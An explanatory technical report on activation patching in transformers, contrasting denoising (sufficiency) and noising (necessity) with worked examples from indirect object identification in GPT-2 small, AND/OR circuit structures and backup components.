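# Denoising and Noising in Activation Patching: Tests of Sufficiency and Necessity

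## Background: components, circuits and copying activations between runs

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, and researchers use it mostly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They can copy numbers from a working run into a failing one, or from a failing run into a working one, and the two experiments often lead to different conclusions about the same part of the network.

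The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Choosing the name that has occurred only once solves the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on 100,000 such sentences and found that it scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

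The attention head L9H9 in that model shows the problem. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 IOI sentences with copies that used three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and the rule did not apply. When they copied L9H9's output from the IOI run into the run on the altered sentence, the score of the right name relative to the wrong one rose by 2.575 on average. When they copied its output in the other direction, the same score in the IOI run fell by only 0.294. L9H9 ranks first among the model's 144 heads in the first experiment and twelfth in the second. Both measurements are sound, but they test different things, so how important the head appears depends on which one is used.

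### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of the information it extracts from them, and writes the result at the current position. In the Mary sentence, a head at the final word can put most of its weight on "Mary" and carry that name to where the model predicts the next word. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector at that position into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function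 to each, and projects the result back down to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

Heads and MLPs do not pass their outputs directly to one another. Each adds its output to a running sum, with one vector per token position, and every later component takes its input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, its value after the last layer is

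residual stream = embedding + Σ over all layers (outputs of the heads + output of the MLP)

This structure makes patching possible. Overwriting L9H9 changes one term of the sum and leaves unchanged what the other heads in its layer and all the earlier layers have written. But the later components compute nonlinear functions of the whole sum, so the effect of changing one term on the final output can depend on the other terms. This dependence is why the two experiments on L9H9 give different results.

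An activation is the value that some part of the network takes on a particular input. It is a vector for an attention head or an MLP layer, and a single number for a neuron. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations differ from prompt to prompt. In this report, a component is any part whose output a researcher can overwrite, whether a neuron, a head or a whole MLP layer. The researcher can overwrite that output at every token position or at just one.

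### Logits, the logit difference and circuits

At the last position, the model converts the final residual stream into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

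logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". On this scale, an effect of 2.575 is very large for one head, and an effect of 0.294 is modest.

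The logit difference suits a network that works by addition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the case of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model is doing. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" has no such fixed size: adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels out any component that raises both names equally, such as one that registers that some name should come next. (There is a catch. If the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that simply damages the model will pull the two logits together and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately for this reason.)

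One can draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is the part of that graph that carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI that contains 26 of the 144 heads. Such a proposal is a fairly strong hypothesis about the model, since it implies that the rest of the graph could stop responding to the names without much harm to the task. Researchers patch components one at a time to find candidates for a circuit, and patch many together to check the circuit they have put together.

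### Copying activations from one run into another

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the general procedure with a question about factual recall: which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome"? Their second prompt is "The Louvre is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The steps are:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one key fact and lead to different outputs.
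2. Choose the activations to test, for example the outputs of the MLP layers.
3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save those activations.
4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved one.
5. Read the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" and compare them with those of the run without the patch.
6. Repeat for every other MLP layer.

After the overwrite in step 4, the rest of the model computes as normal. Later heads and MLPs take their input from a residual stream that contains one term from the other run, and their outputs may change as a result, so the final logits reflect both the patched layer and these later changes. The result usually lies between the outputs of the two ordinary runs. If patching layer 5 raises "Paris" relative to "Rome" and patching layer 9 barely does, then layer 5's output has more effect on which landmark's city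 the model outputs, at least in this experiment.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swap words only for others of equal token length. Each component also needs its own run, so testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. For larger models, researchers often use a faster gradient-based approximation that Nanda developed in *Attribution Patching*.

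Which prompt counts as clean depends on the behaviour under study. If that behaviour is answering "Rome", "The Colosseum is in" is the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" is the corrupted one. The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary prompt that the model completes correctly, but the correct answer is not "Rome". The steps above copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which is noising. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run is denoising.

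### Why a second prompt and not zeros

A simpler way to test a component is ablation, which overwrites the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. But an activation usually carries several kinds of information at once. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states where something is, and that its subject is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes its share of all this information. If the answer then changes, the researcher knows that the component mattered for at least one of these properties, but not which.

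A matched prompt changes one property and holds the others still. Heimersheim and Nanda run through several partners for the Colosseum sentence:

| Pair of prompts | What differs, and so what patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" / "The Louvre is in" | The landmark |
| "The Colosseum is in" / "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language of the text |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" / "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Which attribute of the landmark the model should give |

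A component that only detects that the text is English will have nearly the same activation on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts. Copying that activation from one run to the other barely changes the output, so activation patching rightly does not identify the component as important.

Zero is also an arbitrary value. A component may never output it in ordinary use, and later components may depend on the component's typical output as a sort of constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results on IOI. They thought this might be the reason, and used averages instead. An activation from a second prompt is a value that the model does produce, although in the patched run the activations around it come from a different sentence.

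This selectivity is also a limitation, because patching cannot detect what the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will pick out components that deal with the person, but it will miss any that establish that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for one. A component with no effect in a patching experiment may therefore still be essential to the task.

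### Where the method came from

The idea came to language model research from the statistics of cause and effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from a medical example: a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on their health. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and about 13 times after "The man said that". The researchers ran GPT-2 on the nurse sentence with a neuron set to its value from the man sentence, and measured how much the ratio changed.

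Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar design to look for stored facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, then used denoising, restoring single internal states to their clean values to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 of those points. Wang and colleagues worked mainly in the other direction, inserting activations from sentences with three random names into runs on IOI sentences and looking for drops in the logit difference. They also refined the technique so that a patch could act only along chosen connections, and called this path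 patching.

By the end of 2022 researchers were using both directions, under confusing names. "Causal tracing" can mean the noise-based method of Meng and colleagues or denoising in general, "resample ablation" usually means noising, and "interchange intervention" covers both. In the gender-bias experiments of Vig and colleagues, the two directions gave nearly the same effects across attention heads, and their framework was built on the assumption that a component's effect did not depend on the state of the rest of the model. This made it easy to assume that the direction mattered little. Heimersheim and Nanda explicitly distinguished the two in April 2024, arguing that denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, so neither result implies the other.

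## The two experiments, step by step

Denoising and noising start from the same two unpatched runs, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. They differ in which run supplies the saved activation and which receives it. In this example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and the component is the attention head L9H9. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", even in runs on the corrupted prompt, which contains neither name.

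### Denoising

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of L9H9.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches L9H9, overwrite the head's output with the saved clean one.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Read the score and subtract the score from step 2.

A rise means this one head's clean output restored some preference for "Mary" while the model was otherwise processing a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol.

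### Noising

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of L9H9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the score.
3. Run the clean prompt again, and overwrite the output of L9H9 with the saved corrupted one.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Read the score and subtract it from the score in step 2.

A fall means that the model did worse without L9H9's clean output, even though it received the clean sentence and every other component could work normally.

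### What happens after the overwrite

In both experiments, every component after the patch can change in response to it. For L9H9, these components are the MLP in layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11. Their changes can account for nearly the whole effect of a patch. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state in a corrupted run but kept the later MLPs at that token position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, because they had been acting through those MLPs. States in higher layers kept most of their effect.

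A patch also brings in the results of earlier computation. The clean output of L9H9 depends on what the layers below it computed from the clean prompt. Restoring a late component can therefore bring back a behaviour even though the earlier components it depends on are still corrupted, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

### The four runs

The two ordinary runs and the two patched runs fill a two-by-two table:

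| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the model clean** | Y11: clean run | Y10: noising |
| **Rest of the model corrupted** | Y01: denoising | Y00: corrupted run |

The first digit gives the state of the rest of the model and the second gives the state of the component, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. ("Rest of the model" is slightly loose. The components after the patch respond to it, so in Y01 and Y10 their activations may match neither ordinary run. Strictly, the first digit says which prompt the model is running on.)

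Each experiment compares the two entries in one row:

D = Y01 − Y00, the denoising effect

N = Y11 − Y10, the noising effect

Both are positive for a component that helps. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use a notation that makes the relation between them exact. Write the residual stream just after the attention heads of layer 9 as r + h, where h is the output of L9H9 and r is everything else in the sum at that point. Let r′ and h′ be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt. All later computation is one fixed function Φ of the two, so

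D = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

N = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

Both lines use the same two head outputs, h and h′, and only the background differs. If Φ were a sum of separate contributions from r and h, the background would cancel and D would equal N. In a transformer it usually does not cancel, and the difference N − D is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

Overwriting the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position, is an easy way to check patching code. This leaves no background, so from that layer on the denoised run is identical to the clean run and the noised run is identical to the corrupted one. D and N should therefore both equal Y11 − Y00. If they do not, the code has a bug.

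Whether a patch counts as noising or denoising depends on the behaviour under study, because that behaviour determines which prompt is "clean" and which is "corrupted". Studying "Paris" instead of "Rome" with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts swaps the labels and reverses the sign of the score. The noising experiment then becomes a denoising experiment, and its result is exactly the same number.

### Normalised effects and a worked example

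A logit difference of 1 is a large effect if the two ordinary runs differ by 2, and a small one if they differ by 10. Researchers therefore often divide by the gap between the ordinary runs:

normalised D = (Y01 − Y00) / (Y11 − Y00)

normalised N = (Y11 − Y10) / (Y11 − Y00)

A normalised value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that denoising restored the full clean score or that noising lowered the score to the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda normalise their logit differences in this way. Meng and colleagues report raw probabilities, which can be converted. Their best single state regained 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, so its normalised D is about 0.47.

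Suppose the clean run scores 3.6 and the corrupted run scores 0. (These numbers are invented, though 3.6 is close to GPT-2 small's average on IOI.) Patching one head changes the score to 0.1 in the corrupted run and to 2.5 in the clean run.

| | Calculation | Effect | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.1 − 0 | D = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Noising | 3.6 − 2.5 | N = 1.1 | 0.31 |

Read plainly, D means that restoring only this head recovers about 3% of the lost score, and N means that corrupting only this head removes about 31% of that same amount. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would probably drop the head from the list of candidates, while one who ran only the second would put it near the top.

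Real heads behave like this. L5H5 in GPT-2 small helps register that "John" has already occurred in the sentence. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a D of 0.020 and an N of 1.082 for it, which places it nineteenth among the 144 heads by denoising and second by noising. L9H9 shows the opposite pattern, with a large D and a small N.

These figures are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and individual pairs vary a lot. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of D across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. When normalising, it is safer to divide the average effect by the average gap between the two ordinary runs' scores than to average the ratios from each pair, because a pair with nearly equal scores can produce an enormous ratio.

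### Values below 0 and above 1

The normalised effects, D and N, can fall outside the range 0 to 1. When the clean run scores higher than the corrupted one, a negative value means the component works against the behaviour. For example, attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which is usually the correct one. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run lowers the logit difference by 1.614, and corrupting its output in the clean run raises it by 1.249, so D and N are both negative.

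In denoising, a value above 1, such as 1.2, means that the patched run scores higher than the clean run, not that the behaviour is more than fully explained. This can happen when a patch restores components that favour the right answer but leaves out others that oppose it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make a circuit appear to recover more than the full behaviour, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

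In noising, a value above 1 means the patched run scores below the corrupted run. Similarly, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit was corrupted, the remaining heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well removed that effect.

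### Ablation and causal tracing

Several related methods also overwrite activations, and the quickest way to classify them is by the prompt the model is running on during the overwrite.

| Method | The model runs on | The component receives | The result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted prompt | Its clean activation | What restores the behaviour |
| Noising | Clean prompt | Its corrupted activation | What breaks the behaviour |
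| Zero ablation | Clean prompt | Zeros | What breaks the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | Clean prompt | Its average over a dataset | What breaks the behaviour |
| Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues ran it | Clean prompt with noise added to the subject's embeddings | Its clean activation | What restores the behaviour |

Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also damage a working run and measure how much performance drops, but they remove more than the difference between two prompts. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a related point for a simplified one-block model in which the ablations edit weights instead of activations. In that model, the effect of patching a component depends on the contrast it carries between the two prompts, the effect of ablating it depends on its value on one prompt, and neither quantity limits the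 other.

Ablation also has no denoising counterpart. Zeros and dataset averages do not come from a run on a particular second prompt, so the bottom row of the four-run table stays empty and D is undefined. Patching in an average can still be denoising, however. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages a head's output over many clean runs and inserts the result into a corrupted run. In one example, the clean prompt gives the pairs Hot → Cold and Big → Small, and the model must then complete the pair that starts with "Clean". The corrupted prompt replaces "Hot" and "Big" with "House" and "Eagle", so the pairs are no longer opposites. The paper measures how much the patch raises the probability of "Dirty". This is denoising because the model runs on the corrupted prompt and the patch restores the behaviour.

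Causal tracing is also a form of denoising, even though it uses random noise to corrupt the prompt. Meng and colleagues drew that noise from a Gaussian distribution with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The researcher doesn't have to write a second prompt, but the method is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, the model can still give the right completion. A noised prompt also has no right answer of its own, so a researcher who wants to measure a logit difference must choose the wrong answer for the comparison some other way.

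### One name, several experiments

Inconsistent terminology makes this literature hard to read. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term "causal tracing" because it has two meanings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues list it among the names for computing the "natural indirect effect", which, as they define it, is what noising measures. Vig and colleagues had used "natural indirect effect" for the other quantity. They kept the original sentence and gave the component its value from the edited one, which is D if the edited sentence counts as clean. The two groups follow different conventions from the statistics literature.

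The term "activation patching" is also ambiguous. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use it for both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as copying a clean state into a corrupted run, and *Weight Patching* (2026) treats this as the standard form. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that activation patching contains an interaction term, they mean noising. Even "noising" has a second use. Zhang and Nanda call the corruption of embeddings "Gaussian noising", although their experiments then restore clean activations. Readers can reliably tell which procedure a paper used only from its methods section, which should specify the prompt the patched model was running on.

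### The usual direction and the cost

Early studies used both denoising and noising. Zhang and Nanda compared metrics and kinds of corruption in 2023, but they tested only denoising and left a comparison of the two directions to later work.

Noising has since become the usual method for ranking components, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) also uses it by default in its software library for reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses during training. The library treats the preferred response to a prompt as the clean input and the rejected response as the corrupted one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* uses denoising instead, so two published lists of "important heads" may rank heads by different quantities.

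Running both directions takes about twice as much compute as running one, because every component needs a patched run in each. Patching every head of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 patched runs plus two ordinary runs, or 290 for each pair of prompts. Nadaf patches whole attention and MLP layers, which takes 64 patched runs per direction in a 32-layer model. Both directions use the same two ordinary runs. The clean run supplies the activations for denoising and the baseline for noising, while the corrupted run supplies the activations for noising and the baseline for denoising. Computing a normalised effect in one direction already requires both runs, so a researcher who saved the activations from each can start the other direction without repeating them.

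## Why AND-like and OR-like structures make the two directions disagree

L5H5 looks important under noising and nearly irrelevant under denoising, while L9H9 shows the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements by how later components combine their inputs. In their three-component example, A and B both feed C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the score is the value of C.

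### Three ways to combine two inputs

C might need both inputs (C = A AND B), need at least one of them (C = A OR B), or add them up (C = A + B). Patching one input always leaves the model in a mixed state, with one input clean and the other corrupted:

| A | B | How to reach this state | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Denoise A, or noise B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
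| 0 | 1 | Denoise B, or noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising A and noising B produce the same mixed state, with A clean and B corrupted. The denoising effect D compares that state with the corrupted run, while the noising effect N compares it with the clean run. Under AND, the mixed state scores no better than the corrupted run, so D is 0 and N is the whole gap between the two runs. Under OR, it scores as well as the clean run, so D is the whole gap and N is 0. Under addition, its score is halfway between those of the two runs, so D equals N.

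The effects of every single patch are therefore:

| Patched component | AND: D | AND: N | OR: D | OR: N | Addition: D | Addition: N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the structure is an AND, noising each component in turn finds all three, while denoising each in turn finds only C. If it is an OR, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. If it is additive, both directions find all three. Both directions find C in every case because patching it overrides whatever it received from A and B.

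Since denoising A and noising B give the same state, their effects must add up to the gap between the two ordinary runs:

D(A) + N(B) = Y11 − Y00

For AND this is 0 + 1 = 1, for OR it is 1 + 0 = 1, and for addition it is 1 + 1 = 2. The identity holds as long as A and B together carry everything that differs between the runs. If patching one input has zero effect in one direction, patching the other input in the opposite direction has the full effect, so a researcher who runs both directions will not miss a plain AND or a plain OR.

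(Readers who check these tables against Heimersheim and Nanda's text will run into a slip. Their bullet on noising an OR circuit twice has "denoising" where they mean noising. It should read that only noising C breaks the output, and that noising found only one of the circuit's components.)

### The two failures mirror each other

The blind spot of denoising and the blind spot of noising are one fact under two labellings. "C is on only if A and B are both on" means the same as "C is off if A or B is off", so an AND for being on is an OR for being off. Logicians know this as De Morgan's law. In numbers, AND is the product ab. Replacing every 1 with 0 and every 0 with 1, in the inputs and in the output, gives

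1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

which equals 1 whenever a or b is 1, and that is OR.

The same swap of 0s and 1s turns the clean run into the corrupted run. A patch that copied a 1 into a run of 0s now copies a 0 into a run of 1s, so denoising becomes noising. Under this swap, the claim that denoising misses the inputs of an AND becomes the claim that noising misses the inputs of an OR. Addition stays the same, since 2 − [(1 − a) + (1 − b)] = a + b, so neither direction has an advantage when the inputs are added.

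Whether a structure is AND-like depends on the behaviour under study as well as on the weights. Suppose a neuron promotes "Prize" only after both "Nobel" and "Peace". The neuron is an AND for producing "Prize" but an OR for not producing it, because one wrong word is enough.

### A toy network with real transformer parts

Truth tables assume that components are either on or off, which isn't true of any transformer's components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the same three cases from ordinary network parts. Their toy model has one layer, two attention heads (A1 and A2), and a residual stream that is a single number. Its input is zero, so each head outputs only its bias, which is 1. The sum of the two outputs, x, goes through an activation function to produce the model's output. Chen and colleagues corrupt a head by replacing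 its output with zero instead of using a second prompt.

The activation function uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For AND, Chen and colleagues chose ReLU(x − 1). With one clean head, x is 1 and the output is ReLU(0) = 0. With two, x is 2 and the output is ReLU(1) = 1. For OR, they chose 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there as x increases. For addition, they used ReLU(x) and raised the bias of A2 to 1.5 so the two heads contribute different amounts.

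| Heads with clean output | AND: ReLU(x − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | Addition: ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the addition column, denoising A1 gives a gain of 1 − 0 = 1, and noising it gives a loss of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. For A2, the gain and the loss are both 1.5. In the other two columns, D and N differ as they do in the truth tables.

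Nothing about the heads changes between the AND column and the OR column. What changes is where the function bends: AND has a threshold that one head cannot get past, and OR has a ceiling that one head already reaches. Moving the bend gives every case in between (here both biases are 1):

| Function | Neither | One head | Both | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1), a full AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
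| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(x), addition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 − ReLU(1.3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a full OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The "-like" in AND-like and OR-like allows for such cases. With a threshold of 0.5, N is twice D, but a denoising experiment would still detect both heads. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a smooth version of a ceiling. Either of two neurons alone drives a third close to the top of an S-shaped curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so adding the other neuron has little effect.

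### When a chain is AND-like and when it is not

Heimersheim and Nanda describe serial components, such as a head that depends on an earlier one, as the form AND takes in real transformers. But serial order alone does not make the two directions disagree. In a chain where A feeds B and B passes what it receives to the output, denoising A sets B to 1 and restores the output, while noising A sets B to 0 and breaks it. Patching B directly has the same effects on the output, so denoising and noising both find both components.

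The chain becomes AND-like when B also needs a second input and the corrupted prompt has changed that input too. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and neuron L1N42 responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words, so both of the neuron's inputs change.

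| Patched activation | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Output of L0H0 | No recovery: the second word is still random | Breaks the behaviour |
| Embedding of "Peace" | No recovery: the first word is still random | Breaks the behaviour |
| Output of L1N42 | Full recovery | Breaks the behaviour |

If the corrupted prompt replaced only "Nobel" and kept "Peace", the neuron's other input would be clean in both runs. Restoring L0H0 would then supply the only missing input, and the circuit would behave like a plain chain.

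Patching the first component in a chain can also have no effect in either direction if that component reaches the output by another route. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In a network, suppose A adds 1 to the output through B and subtracts 1 from it directly. Patching A in either direction changes nothing, although patching B does. The residual stream creates such routes throughout the network. Mueller therefore advises against assuming that a component matters for the output just because it matters for a later component that does, unless its whole contribution has to pass through that later component.

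### Structures that no single patch can find

Mueller recommends a rule for using the two directions together: count a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour *or* if inserting it produces the behaviour. The rule catches every input of a plain AND and of a plain OR. It fails when the two are nested. Consider four components and the output

(A OR B) AND (E OR F)

A and B might be two heads that both mark which name to copy, and E and F might be two heads that both carry the name. The model needs one head from each pair. The clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0.

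| Patched components | Output after noising | Output after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 1) = 1 | (1 OR 0) AND (0 OR 0) = 0 |
| A and B | (0 OR 0) AND (1 OR 1) = 0 | (1 OR 1) AND (0 OR 0) = 0 |
| A and E | (0 OR 1) AND (0 OR 1) = 1 | (1 OR 0) AND (1 OR 0) = 1 |

The row for A also applies to B, E and F. Noising any one of them leaves the output at its clean value because the other component in its pair still works. Denoising any one leaves the output at its corrupted value because the other pair is still corrupted. D and N are therefore 0 for all four components, so the two directions agree, but neither identifies the components that matter.

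Patching two components at a time reveals the structure. Of the six possible pairs, noising both A and B, or both E and F, breaks the output, and denoising any of the other four pairs restores it. Noising therefore shows which components can stand in for each other, and denoising shows which combinations are enough to restore the output.

By the mirror argument, patching a single input also has no effect in (A AND B) OR (E AND F). The same is true if C turns on when at least two of three inputs are clean. Corrupting one input leaves two clean, which is enough, while restoring one gives only one, which is too few. In general, when C needs at least k of n equal inputs, denoising has an effect only once it restores k of them together, and noising only once it corrupts n − k + 1. Denoising a single input therefore has an effect only when k = 1, which is OR, and noising a single input only when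 k = n, which is AND.

The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the sets tested. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each needs its own patched run in each direction. Keeping one component corrupted and testing the others again takes fewer runs. With A held corrupted, the example above reduces to B AND (E OR F), so noising B now breaks the output. But A had no effect of its own, so the first round of results gave no reason to start with it. Mueller sees this as the hard part of the problem and suggests a compromise, greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time.

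Denoising and noising can also both miss a backup that activates only when another component fails. In a textbook case that Mueller cites, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. This is an OR with both inputs active. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. Suppose a backup head works like Billy's rock in the variant and writes nothing while an earlier main head is active. Its clean activation is then 0, and its corrupted activation is also 0 because the corrupted prompt gives it nothing to write. Patching the backup in either direction replaces 0 with 0, so denoising finds the main head but not the backup, even though the structure is OR-like.

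*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A silent backup and a truly irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same zero effect under single ablation, so no score computed from those quantities on the intact model can distinguish them. The difference appears only once the main components are ablated, so the paper ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows then.

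### A yes-or-no score can create the same pattern

Components whose effects simply add up can still look like an AND or an OR if the researcher scores only whether the model's answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that this can happen in its simplified model, where, for some pairs of prompts, patching in any one of several additive components flips the decision but ablating any one of them does not.

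In a small example, two components each contribute 4 to a score when clean and 1 when corrupted, and the model gives the right answer if the score is above a cut-off. The score is 8 when both components are clean, 5 when one is, and 2 when neither is. Patching one component changes the score by 3 in either direction, so D and N are equal when measured on the score. Measured by whether the answer is right, the pair looks like an OR if the cut-off is 3, because one clean component is enough, and like an AND if the cut-off is 6, because both must be clean.

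*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows the effect in real models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those examples, ablating any single head did not change the answer. The heads were still contributing separately, since ablating single heads cut the margin of the answer from prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Counting only changed answers misses these contributions and makes the heads look interchangeable. The pattern also varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, this share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. A continuous score such as the logit difference avoids this confusion, but it does not remove the effects of thresholds and ceilings inside the network.

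### What these structures look like in transformers

Attention heads are a natural source of AND-like behaviour because a head multiplies its attention weights, which determine where it reads, by the information it extracts from those positions. If one earlier component determines where the head reads and another supplies the content, restoring only one of them leaves either the position or the content wrong.

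This probably explains the results for L5H5. Its clean output helps later heads avoid the wrong name. Denoising it in the sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol barely moves the score, because that sentence has no "Mary" for those heads to copy. The clean sentence does contain "Mary", but when L5H5 is noised there, the later heads lose the signal they need and the score falls sharply.

Pairs of heads in the IOI circuit also behave this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairings of the S-inhibition heads, which turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name, with the earlier heads that help detect the repetition. In every pairing, noising one head did less damage when the other was already corrupted, as expected if the S-inhibition head needs the earlier one. The reduction ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 in logit difference, so some dependencies are strong and others very weak.

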